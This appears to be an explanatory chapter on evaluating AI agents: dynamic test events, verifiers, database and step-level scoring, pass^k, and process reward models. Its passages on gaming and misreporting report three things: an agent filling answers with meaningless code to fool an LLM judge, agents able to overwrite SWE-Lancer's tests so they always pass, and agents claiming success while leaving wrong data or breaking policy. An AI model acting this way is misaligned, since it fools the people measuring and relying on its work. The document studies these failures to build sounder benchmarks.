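The tester adds two events. One minute into the run on the virtual clock, the user moves the meeting to 16:00, and the agent receives a message. Straight after the agent's first calendar search following that message, a colleague books the small room from 16:00 to 16:30, and the agent receives no message. An arrow in the graph ensures that the colleague can't act before the user does.

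If a search takes one minute, the run goes as follows. The agent searches the calendar and finds the small room free at 15:30. The user then writes that the meeting is now at 16:00. The agent searches again and finds both rooms free, since the meeting in the large room ends at 16:00. As soon as this search finishes, the colleague takes the small room, so the agent's search result is already out of date.

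The user's message changes what counts as success, so the tester changes the required start time from 15:30 to 16:00 and keeps the other three checks. If the tester deleted the time check instead, the verifier would accept a booking at any hour.

After the colleague's booking, the agent needs a new plan, but the test's checks stay the same. The user still wants a free room for half an hour at 16:00, and the agent can still book the large one. An agent that keeps to the small room and moves the meeting to 16:30 fails, because nobody agreed to a later time.

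This works neatly only because the checks describe what the user wants. If the original verifier had checked for the small room by name, the tester would have had to rewrite that check after each event, first to allow either room and then to require the large one.

Before using the new verifier, the tester can try it on bookings with known verdicts:

| Events that have occurred | Agent's booking | Correct verdict |
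|---|---|---|
| None | Small room, 15:30 | Accept |
| User's change | Small room, 15:30 | Reject |
| User's change | Either room, 16:00 | Accept |
| Both | Small room, 16:00 | Reject |
| Both | Large room, 16:00 | Accept |
| Both | Small room, 16:30 | Reject |

The last row goes beyond the validation in *DynaWeave*, which tries one outdated solution and one adapted solution. A faulty verifier that accepted any start time from 16:00 onwards would pass that validation but wrongly accept the booking at 16:30.

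Even with a perfect verifier, an agent can succeed by luck. After its second search, it may happen to choose the large room without noticing that the small one is no longer available. The tester can add a version in which the colleague takes the large room instead. An agent that always picks the same room without checking again will then fail one of the two versions.

### New versions and new tasks

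In these examples the environment changes while the agent works, but ProEvolve, the framework behind the online-shop experiment by Li and colleagues, changes it between runs. ProEvolve represents the shop as a graph whose points are pieces of data, such as a customer ID or an order number, and whose arrows include tools that lead from one piece to another. A language model proposes an edit to this graph, and the system generates the matching code, data and tests.

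Li and colleagues repeated their sequence of additions, shortcuts and removals 50 times, starting from the same shop each time but making different edits. This produced 200 versions, including the starting ones, and 3,000 tasks. A smaller set for airline booking has 20 versions and 300 tasks.

Planning the edits on a graph helps keep related parts consistent. For example, if the shop gains instalment payments, its orders and checkout tools may need to change too. In the tool-update experiment by Liu and colleagues, a model instead edited the code of existing servers directly. Each run uses a single version in both approaches, so neither tests whether an agent notices a change halfway through a task.

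A regularly renewed task pool keeps the same rules but replaces the tasks. One example from 2026 is Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks that covers 55 industry domains and had more than 300 expert contributors. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* describes a rolling release meant to keep the tasks fresh for successive generations of models. It also reports a separate score that excludes tasks requiring commercial software, paid services or licensed data, so that an agent doesn't gain just from having access to them.

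Renewing the tasks limits the damage when some leak, and it lets the organisers add harder ones as agents improve. It also makes scores from different dates harder to compare. If an agent scores 24% in spring and its successor scores 30% in autumn, the autumn tasks may have been easier. Running both agents on the autumn tasks would show whether the successor is better, as long as the older agent is still available.

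### Realism against control

A single run is weak evidence of how well an agent handles a scheduled change, because the model's choices can vary from run to run. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 Gaia2 scenarios seven times on each of three versions of the test software, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent. Every scheduled event arrived on time, yet repeated runs of the same scenario on the same software sometimes ended differently.

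The tester also decides how noisy the environment is, and that can affect scores as much as the choice of model. When Froger and colleagues varied the rate of tool errors and irrelevant events, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% with no noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest. Which score best predicts performance in a real workplace depends on how often such errors and events occur there.

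Highly artificial tests give up realism to make causes easier to identify. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to choose among four actions according to a hidden rule, which it can investigate by trying out cases of its own. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9. When the rule was held constant, the average over eight models rose by about 6 points, but GPT-6 Sol barely improved. This comparison shows that most of its difficulty, which a reader could easily have blamed on the change, lay in learning the rule in the first place.

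Automatic generation introduces faults. ARE's phones contain some inconsistencies that the developers have not yet dealt with. For example, a message may mention a photo that doesn't exist, or someone may send a message when their calendar shows they are busy. In ProEvolve, 96.0% of the shop versions and 86.7% of the airline versions had no detected bugs in their tools, and Li and colleagues filtered out the rest before building further. About half of the software test failures were caused by mistakes in the tests themselves.

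Even a few faulty tasks can distort a comparison. When Caciolai and colleagues machine-translated Gaia2 scenarios into ten languages, translation errors made 6.4% of the scenario-language pairs unsolvable. They estimate that such errors caused about 35% of the drop in Claude Opus 4.7's performance outside English. Faulty events could similarly distort a comparison between static and dynamic tasks, because an agent that faces an impossible task gets the same score as one that failed to adapt. Running a known good solution through every dynamic task would expose the impossible ones. Finding subtler faults, such as an event that gives misleading information, requires reading a sample of the failed runs.

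## Scoring the end state and repeated runs

An end-state check compares an agent's final result with what the task required. The tester checks the answer if the user asked a question, and can inspect the database or review the agent's changes if the user asked for a change. Code does most of the checking, so it takes few resources and usually gives the same verdict every time. But a mistake in the code also recurs every time, and such mistakes have led to wrong scores on several well-known benchmarks.

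### Matching an answer

Suppose a user asks the office assistant when the small room is next free, and the reference answer is "15:30". Whole-string matching accepts only that exact text, so it rejects "3:30 pm" and "It is free at 15:30". Substring matching accepts any reply that contains "15:30", including "It is not free at 15:30" and a list of every half-hour in the day.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which developers can use to examine a test for problems like these. The checklist includes allowing for equivalent wordings and negation, and choosing questions that an agent can't pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer. Stating the required format in the task also helps. If an assistant is told to reply only with a time in 24-hour format and answers "3:30 pm",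 Zhu and colleagues would count that as a real failure.

### Comparing the final database with a reference

When the task is to change something, the agent's own account of the result is poor evidence. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore score customer-service agents mainly by the database they leave behind. The agent works for an airline or an online shop. It has tools for the company's database and a written policy to follow, and a language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, the grader resets the data and replays a reference list of actions to produce the correct database. It then compares this with the one the agent left, and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. The score is

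r = r_database × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1, so a run must pass both checks.

Comparing the final database with a single reference works only if each task has one correct outcome. If two meeting rooms were free, the comparison would reject one of the two correct bookings. The tester could store two references or add a rule to the request, such as "take the smallest free room".

Yao and colleagues describe a full score as necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent might leave the database in the right state despite breaking the policy, for example by changing a flight before the customer agreed to the price.

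In *τ-bench*, only the agent can change the data. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a telephone company whose customers can also act, because a customer whose mobile data has stopped working may have to change a setting on their own phone. The telephone tasks are built from small faults, each with three pieces of code: one creates the fault (switching on airplane mode), one fixes it (switching airplane mode off), and one is an assertion, which tests whether a condition holds at the end (the phone has service). Combining the faults gave 2,285 tasks, from which the team chose 114.

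In this part of the benchmark, the assertions alone decide whether a run succeeds. A program first tests every task by applying the fixes. The task must remain unsolved until all the fixes are in place, and the assertions must then hold.

Assertions and full comparisons fail in different ways. A full comparison catches any unwanted change, such as the deletion of another team's meeting, but it may reject a booking titled "Catch-up with Sam" because the reference has "Meeting with Sam". An assertion that the small room has a booking at 15:30 accepts either title, but it would miss the deleted meeting unless the tester added a check for it.

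### Checking each write action

The Gaia2 verifier checks each of the agent's changes against a reference, the smallest set of write actions that completes the task. It ignores read actions, so an agent can search freely within the step limit.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to book a room and then email Sam to say which one. The reference contains two write actions, a calendar entry and an email, with an arrow from the entry to the email because the email depends on the booking. The verifier begins by counting how often the agent used each write tool. One calendar entry and one email match the reference, while two emails would fail the run immediately. It then takes the reference actions in order of dependency and looks for an agent action to match each one, using four tests:

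1. Consistency: the two actions must use the same tool with equivalent inputs. The language model judges only free text, such as the body of the email.
2. Causality: the agent must have carried out every action that this one depends on. An email sent before the booking fails, even if it names the right room.
3. Timing: if the task sets a delay, the agent's action must fall within a tolerance window around the due time.
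4. Completeness: every reference action must have a match. An agent that books the room but never emails Sam fails.

The Gaia2 verifier is stricter than a comparison of final states. If the assistant books the large room by mistake, deletes the entry and books the small room, the final calendar is correct and a database comparison passes the run. The Gaia2 verifier rejects the run because the agent created two entries and deleted one. Froger and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it separates a clean run from one in which the agent had to correct itself. The difference matters if the first booking sent an invitation to ten people, but it hardly matters for a private calendar entry.

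The verifier also fails an agent that uses a different but equally good set of write actions. For example, an agent that sends a message through the Messages app fails if the reference uses Chats, even when the right person receives the right text. Scenario authors therefore have to state the user's preferences clearly.

On its 450 hand-labelled trajectories, the team also tested a language model that received all the agent's actions and the criteria in one prompt.

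| | Agreement with human labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The figures in the bottom row imply that about 31% of the runs really succeeded, and that the language model marked about a third of the failed ones as successful. A test that relied on the model would have reported a success rate of about 48%.

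Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B, which is far behind current models, so a newer model would probably do better on its own. The comparison still shows how much a weak model gains when code handles the exact checks and the model only answers short questions about text. Changing the model inside the verifier made less difference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7, agreement was 0.96 and recall 0.89, perhaps because the team had adjusted the prompts using Llama.

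The verifier used a language model only to judge free text, but agents could still exploit it. When the team used an early version of the verifier to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its final answers with long strings of meaningless code, which caused the language model to accept them. The team fixed this by adding a check on the style of the message.

### Passing without doing the task

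Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the scorer correctly judges whether the agent succeeded. They examined ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second.

Zhu and colleagues' best-known example is an agent that does nothing. In 38% of *τ-bench*'s airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, applies the policy and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. Its 38% score is higher than the 35% they report for an agent based on GPT-4o, then a leading model. The database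 comparison worked as designed, but an unchanged database is not evidence that the agent understood the rules.

In the online shop, only 6% of tasks have this weakness. Another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks use text copied from the database as the reference answer and check for it by substring matching, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass them.

Running a do-nothing agent is easy and shows what score an agent can get without any skill. On the airline tasks that score is 38%, so a reader should compare a score of 50% with 38%, not with zero. Testers can also require evidence that the agent acted. If both meeting rooms are full, for example, they can check that the agent told the user so, as well as that the calendar is unchanged.

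Agents can also score highly by tampering with the check. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. An agent couldn't read the tests without the password, but it could replace them with ones that always passed, and so score 100% without completing any job.

Other faults lower scores. In OSWorld's web-browser section, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. Many of the checks looked for particular page elements. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points. Fixed rules can also fail to count many successful runs even when nothing has broken, as a later section on web agents explains.

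### Runs that nobody graded

A sound check can still produce a wrong score if the surrounding software fails to run it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that the agent need not be trying to cheat. Liu (2026) found such a case on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes agents' scores and trajectories, and reported it in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*.

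HAL ran nine models on the *τ-bench* airline tasks in two harnesses: Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark, and Generalist, which is meant for any task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower. A reader could easily have concluded that a general-purpose harness makes agents much less accurate.

The cause was how conversations ended. *τ-bench* grades a run only after the agent uses a closing tool (such as a transfer to a human) or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a last message and quit without triggering either. In those runs the grader never ran, and HAL stored the result as a failure. The grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

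Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agents. Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the overall gap. Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but mostly by only a few points.

Most of the increase came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. The benchmark passes these whenever the database is unchanged, so even after the correction, an agent that does nothing can pass them. The evidence is stronger for tasks that require a change, where Generalist's accuracy rose from 28% to 33% and the agent had made the required change in all 23 newly passed runs. The grader had therefore failed some successful runs, but the tie between the harnesses depends partly on the lenient rule for read-only tasks.

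The audit found other faults in HAL's records. The grader replays the reference actions in the same environment that logs the agent's actions, so the grader's actions ended up in 68% of the 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the log showed the complete reference sequence. Anyone scoring the agent's steps from these logs would have credited the agent with the grader's actions. HAL also counted some model calls twice in its cost figures, which exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs.

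Regrading old trajectories with newer code can also change scores. When the developers of τ²-bench corrected the grading of its banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. They had announced that correction, but another update changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks without a warning about comparability. When Liu regraded 800 stored runs with the new criteria, 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction. In a third case, the regrading program misread four files of telephone-support runs and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. It still printed a score for each file, but those scores were 59 to 82 points too low.

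None of these scores looked impossible, so readers could not have spotted the errors from the leaderboard. Liu's main remedy is to publish the share of runs that the grader scored, because readers would have noticed the problem in an entry such as "accuracy 30%, graded 51%". Liu also recommends labelling each logged action with who performed it and naming the grader version behind each score.

HAL's maintainers reproduced the three errors in their data and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks. The notes describe Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound, but the archived scores have not changed.

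### One success or every success

Testers who repeat each task can report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, or pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance of success in all k. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because a company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly for every customer who makes it.

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. To estimate either measure, the tester considers every possible group of k runs chosen from the n. The number of such groups is C(n, k). Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes, so

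pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

If the meeting-room assistant succeeds in six of eight runs and k is 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 groups of four. Only two runs failed, so no group consists entirely of failures, and pass@4 is 1 − 0/70 = 1.00. The six successful runs form C(6, 4) = 15 groups of four, so pass^4 is 15/70 = 0.21.

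A simpler estimate of pass^4 raises the observed success rate to the fourth power, giving 0.75⁴ = 0.32. This is too high on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the fourth power by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Counting groups avoids this bias because, if the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, any group of k runs has a pᵏ chance of containing only successes.

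The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. Pass@k suits work where someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest, such as code with reliable tests. It is a poor measure for agents that book flights, because an airline can't reset its database after a failed attempt the way a test does.

Scorer errors also matter more as k grows. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of successful runs at random, a perfect agent's pass^20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failures at random, an agent that always fails has a pass@20 of 18%. Repeating runs doesn't fix errors in the task itself, such as the impossible requests in *τ-bench*, because a do-nothing agent passes those every time.

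The simulated customer also adds variation. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer in *τ-bench*'s shop had an error rate of 40%, including 12% critical errors. Their own simulated customer for telephone support had a lower error rate of 16%, including 6% critical errors, partly because the simulated phone limits what the customer can do and report. Errors by the simulated customer may therefore explain part of a low pass^k.

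### Twenty runs of 507 workflows

Microsoft's ThinkingBox applies these measures to a benchmark of 507 tasks in online retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempts every task 20 times, always from a fresh copy of the data.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open. To pass, the agent must add the preference to the booking and close the ticket with the correct resolution.

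The test compares a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the final database with a hash of the expected one. The one other check uses a language model to judge whether the reply tells the guest that the room is subject to availability. Only 30 of the 507 tasks include this kind of check on the reply. Because the hashes must match exactly, the same preference worded differently would fail unless the software standardised the text first.

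The table shows the percentage of single runs that passed (pass@1), the percentage of tasks passed at least once in 20 runs, and the percentage of tasks passed in all 20. The last two rows come from Microsoft's post and the others mainly from *One Success Isn't Reliability*.

| Model | Single runs | At least once in 20 | All 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50 | – | 47.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36 | 91.12 | 25.25 |
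| Kimi-K3 | 57.37 | – | 17.60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70 | 89.35 | 10.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91 | 70.02 | 13.81 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66 | 84.22 | 3.16 |

On single runs, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close to separate, with standard errors of 1.91 and 1.63 percentage points. Yet Claude Opus 5 passed nearly twice as many tasks all 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 differ in a similar way. Kimi-K2.6 solved more tasks at least once, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of them every time. (The paper gives Claude Opus 4.6 a lower single-run score, 32.09%, so figures from the two sources may not be fully comparable.)

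GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks in all 20 runs and 45 in none. If it had the same 65% chance of passing every task, it would almost never pass one 20 times in a row. Its successes are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and a company could find out which ones before deciding which tasks to delegate to it. Passing all 20 runs is a strict standard, since an agent that succeeds 97% of the time on a task has only a 54% chance of meeting it.

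Twenty runs per task add up to 10,140 runs per model. Runs of the same task tend to end the same way, so they give less precision than 10,140 different tasks would. The team therefore calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 runs together.

The final database shows that a run failed but not why. The team therefore applied fixed rules to the messages, tool calls and tool responses of each failed run to assign it one main type of failure. On average over 14 models, 79.9% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. In another 10.3%, the agent changed the data but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while telling the user that it had succeeded. In 7.0%, it attempted the work but gave the user an incomplete or contradictory reply, and in the remaining 2.9% it never made the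 required change. These labels describe the recorded behavior and don't establish what caused each failure.

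## Scoring the steps an agent takes

An assistant that makes a mistake and then corrects it passes a check of the final calendar, even if a colleague received a cancellation notice in the meantime. An assistant that picks a free room by luck without searching also passes, as does one that repeats the same search 30 times before booking. Luck, wasted steps, recovery from error and side effects outside the checked data show up only in the trajectory.

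Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much an end-state check can miss. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of *τ-bench*'s airline and shop tasks, then had GPT-5 judge every run on six yes-or-no questions. Did the agent follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it said it had done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions? A run counts as a success only if it passes the benchmark and all six answers are yes:

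U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆

Here U is the benchmark's result and each I is the answer to one question, all scored 0 or 1. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the benchmark's successes failed this stricter test. On the shop tasks, Mistral fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi ahead.

The team read all 131 airline runs that had passed the benchmark but that the judge had failed, and confirmed real violations in about 94% of them. The judge raised few false alarms on those tasks, though this check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so a misquoted price counts as much as a forbidden refund.

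A few runs had passed by accident. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried the action out. When company policy forbade the action, the database stayed correct and the run passed.

Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a correct result that an agent reaches by breaking the rules. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes this from a "false success", in which the agent says it has finished but the end state is wrong. Checking the end state catches false successes, but finding corrupt ones requires scoring the steps.

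### Matching a reference path

The simplest method compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines three pass-or-fail versions. Exact match requires the same calls in the same order, with no extra calls. In-order match allows extra calls as long as the reference calls appear in order. Any-order match requires only that all the reference calls appear.

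Two further measures give a fraction:

call precision = calls in the run that appear in the reference / all calls in the run

call recall = reference calls that appear in the run / all calls in the reference

These describe the calls in a single run, whereas the precision and recall of a scorer describe its verdicts on many runs.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a room for 15:30 and, after it has done so, sends a message moving the meeting to 16:00. Room A is not free at 16:00, but room B is. The tester's reference path has three calls: read the message, find rooms free at 16:00 and book room B.

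| Step | The assistant's call | In the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find rooms free at 15:30 | No |
| 2 | Book room A at 15:30 | No |
| 3 | Read the message about the new time | Yes |
| 4 | Cancel the booking of room A | No |
| 5 | Find rooms free at 16:00 | Yes |
| 6 | Book room B at 16:00 | Yes |

The run fails exact match but passes in-order and any-order match. Its call precision is 3/6, or 0.5, and its call recall is 3/3, or 1.0.

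Every call was right when the assistant made it, although a precision of 0.5 makes half of its work look unnecessary. The user wanted a room at 15:30 during the first two steps, and the cancellation freed a room that the user no longer needed. The tester already knew about the change when writing the reference, but the assistant had to find out about it.

A worse run can score higher on precision. If the assistant skips the cancellation, room A stays booked for a meeting that won't happen, but precision rises to 3/5 (0.6) and the run still passes in-order match. Precision also depends on what counts as the same call. If the tester compares only tool names, both searches and both bookings match the reference, and the original run's precision becomes 5/6 (0.83).

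A tester could write a reference that includes the first booking and its cancellation, but it would suit only agents that had already booked when the message arrived. Path matching works better when the task requires a particular order. LangChain, a company that makes tools for testing agents, suggests strict matching for cases such as looking up a policy before authorising something, and unordered matching for gathering information when the order doesn't matter.

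### Milestones and forbidden events

A tester can also specify only the important events and leave the rest of the path open. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) does this for assistants on a simulated phone with 34 tools. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The agent must turn on the service and look up the contact, in either order, and then call the messaging tool. The correct message must also appear in the database. *ToolSandbox* calls these required events milestones and uses arrows between them to record which must come first.

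To score a run, a program matches each milestone to a moment in the run and rates the match from 0 to 1. It tries all the assignments that respect the arrows and keeps the best average:

S = max over f of (1/m) × Σᵢ sim(vᵢ, f(vᵢ))

Here m is the number of milestones, vᵢ is one milestone, f(vᵢ) is the moment assigned to it and sim is how well the two match. The program compares settings exactly and message texts more loosely. It combines the scores for the parts of a match with a geometric mean, so the whole match scores 0 if any part does. A tester can therefore give no credit for booking the right room at the wrong time.

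The team also defined "minefields", which are events that must not happen. The final score is S if none of them occurs and 0 otherwise. Most minefields belong to impossible tasks. In one, the agent is asked to work out a time difference but cannot find the current time. The minefield is calling the tool that calculates time differences, because the agent would have to invent one of the inputs.

The meeting-room run could have four milestones: the assistant reads the message, the 15:30 booking is gone, the assistant searches for rooms at 16:00, and room B is booked at 16:00. Reading the message must come before the other three milestones, and the search must come before the booking of room B. The run scores 4/4, with no penalty for the earlier search and booking. A minefield could set the score to 0 if the assistant deletes another team's meeting.

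Milestones give partial credit, but runs with equal scores can have very different results. An assistant that books room B without cancelling room A scores 0.75. An assistant that cancels room A, searches again and then runs out of steps also scores 0.75, but it leaves the user with no room. The list of matched milestones is therefore more informative than the average.

Intermediate milestones can also penalise a valid shortcut. If the first search returned the calendar for the whole afternoon, the assistant might not need a second search. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing milestones takes detailed knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision. One expert wrote the scenarios, and another played the agent and checked them.

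An agent can score well on minefields by doing too little, much as it can pass *τ-bench*'s impossible requests by doing nothing. On impossible tasks scored with minefields, a small Mistral model scored 76.8 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although the Mistral model averaged 29.8 over all tasks and GPT-4o averaged 73.0. The small model avoided the forbidden calls largely because it often failed to call tools when it should have.

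### Labelling each step

Instead of writing a list in advance, people can read the run and judge each step in context. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected such labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. The benchmark, which appeared in March 2026, covers 200 tasks in searching for information, using tools and serving customers, with runs by five models. Each step gets one of three labels:

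- +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task.
- 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a result, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action unchanged.

After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. For example, if the assistant had searched for rooms at 17:00 after reading the message, that search and a booking at 17:00 would both get −1. In the original run, all six steps should get +1, including the three that lowered its call precision.

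Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Most steps are correct, so the experts would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.767. They could see suggested labels from three language models, which might have influenced them. When a different group labelled 100 of the runs without suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps.

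The team then tested 20 language models as step scorers, using two measures:

step accuracy = steps with the right label / all steps

first-error accuracy = runs with the first −1 in the right place / all runs

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking enabled, reached a step accuracy of 81.6% and a first-error accuracy of 65.8%. For first-error accuracy, a run with no errors counts as correct if the scorer finds none. The model missed the first error, or reported an error in a faultless run, about a third of the time, which limits its use for diagnosis.

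The uneven mix of labels also inflates step accuracy. In Fan and colleagues' data, more than 60% of steps are labelled +1, so a scorer that gave every step +1 would be more than 60% accurate. The two models whose errors the team examined closely tended to give +1 too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps, perhaps because the usefulness of a search often becomes clear only later in the run.

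The share of correct steps doesn't measure an agent's success, even when every step is labeled correctly. In failed runs on one set of tool-use tasks, 64.3% of the steps were correct. The weakest agent, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up on hard tasks before it could make more mistakes.

### Models trained to score steps

A process reward model scores an agent's individual steps or proposed actions. The agent can use these scores to choose between possible actions, and developers can use them to reward good steps during training. A general language model can do this scoring with suitable instructions, but developers also train models specifically for it.

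One way to define the score is the chance that the agent will eventually succeed if it takes a certain action now. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, write this as

V(s, a) = Pr(y = 1 | s, a)

where s is everything the agent has seen so far, a is the proposed action and y is 1 if the run succeeds. To estimate it, a tester can return to the same point many times, take the action and let the agent finish. Suppose the assistant has read about the new time and cancelled room A. If it succeeds in nine of ten runs after searching for rooms at 16:00, but in only two of ten after booking a room without checking, the estimated values are 0.9 and 0.2.

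These estimates take a lot of computation because each one requires many complete runs, and they are noisy when the number of runs is small. They also depend on the agent that finishes the task, so a sensible step can have a low value if the agent usually makes a mistake later. Human labels are slow to collect, and labels from language models can be unstable.

Still, agents could benefit from a good scorer. In a pilot study, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that at 49% of the points where an agent could choose between tools, it preferred one with a lower success rate than an alternative. They also found that 76% of failed runs remained unrecoverable even after the agent went back four steps.

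*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether scorers can recognise the better of two actions. Each of its 984 cases contains the history of a run, descriptions of the tools, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. Some wrong actions come from asking a model for one step of a known good run, and others come from complete runs that failed. For these, a language model identified the first mistake and proposed a correction.

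An action can be different without being wrong, so three language models judged whether each supposedly correct action was really better. The team kept the cases all three approved, discarded those all three rejected and had people check some of the disputed ones. In a sample of 100 cases, human judgements agreed with the models' verdicts in 96%.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which a scorer chose the correct action. Guessing would score about 50%. The columns show which earlier benchmark the cases came from.

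| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |

ToolPRM-GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model that the team trained for this purpose, has the best average. Four scorers built for mathematics or web browsing, including the mathematics scorer Math-Shepherd, do no better than guessing, so their skill at checking steps in those areas didn't carry over to tool use.

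The trained model's lead comes entirely from BFCL, one of the two benchmarks that supplied its training data. On GTA and ToolTalk, which it had not trained on, it did worse than all three general models. Those models scored below 50% on BFCL, which is puzzling because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had helped check the answers. The general models may have overlooked unusual rules for the tools. In one BFCL case, the agent has to change folder before copying files because the copying tool doesn't accept paths to other folders. Errors in the answers could also explain the low scores.

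When the team used different scorers to choose among eight candidates, those with less than 50% accuracy on the benchmark often made the agent perform worse.

### Rubrics for a whole run

A rubric can assess the way an agent worked without assigning a label to every step. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, use rubrics to train agents that repair software. For each reported fault, a language model writes criteria about where the agent should look, what kind of change it should make, whether it avoids pointless repetition and how many steps it should need. A second model scores the finished run:

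s = Σₖ wₖ × qₖ

Here qₖ scores how well the run meets criterion k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is that criterion's weight. If the weights add up to 1, s also lies between 0 and 1.

For the meeting-room run, a tester might give a weight of 0.5 to acting on the latest message, 0.3 to removing outdated bookings and 0.2 to avoiding repeated searches without new information. The assistant meets all three criteria and scores 1.0. If it had left room A booked, it would have scored 0.7. The second search doesn't lower the score, because the assistant had a new time to search for.

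The weights are a judgement about what matters, and a careless choice could reward a tidy failure more than an untidy success. Han and colleagues prevent this by combining the rubric score with the result of the software's tests:

R = (1 − γ) × s if the run fails

R = γ + (1 − γ) × s if the run passes

where γ is between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.7, failed runs receive between 0 and 0.3 and successful ones between 0.7 and 1. The rubric can change the order within each group, but it can't move a failed run above a successful one.

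A 30-billion-parameter model trained with rewards based only on the tests solved 61.1% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With the combined reward, it solved 63.5%, or 12 more tasks, and used about 10% fewer tokens per task. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 36.2% to 38.9%, also with about 10% fewer tokens. The gains in success are small, but the rubric seems to have reduced wasted work without making the agents less successful.

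A rubric can still favour one solution over another equally good one. For example, if the rubric names the file the agent should edit, a correct repair in another file loses points. The combined reward limits this penalty, since that repair still scores above every failed attempt.

### When the path should affect the score

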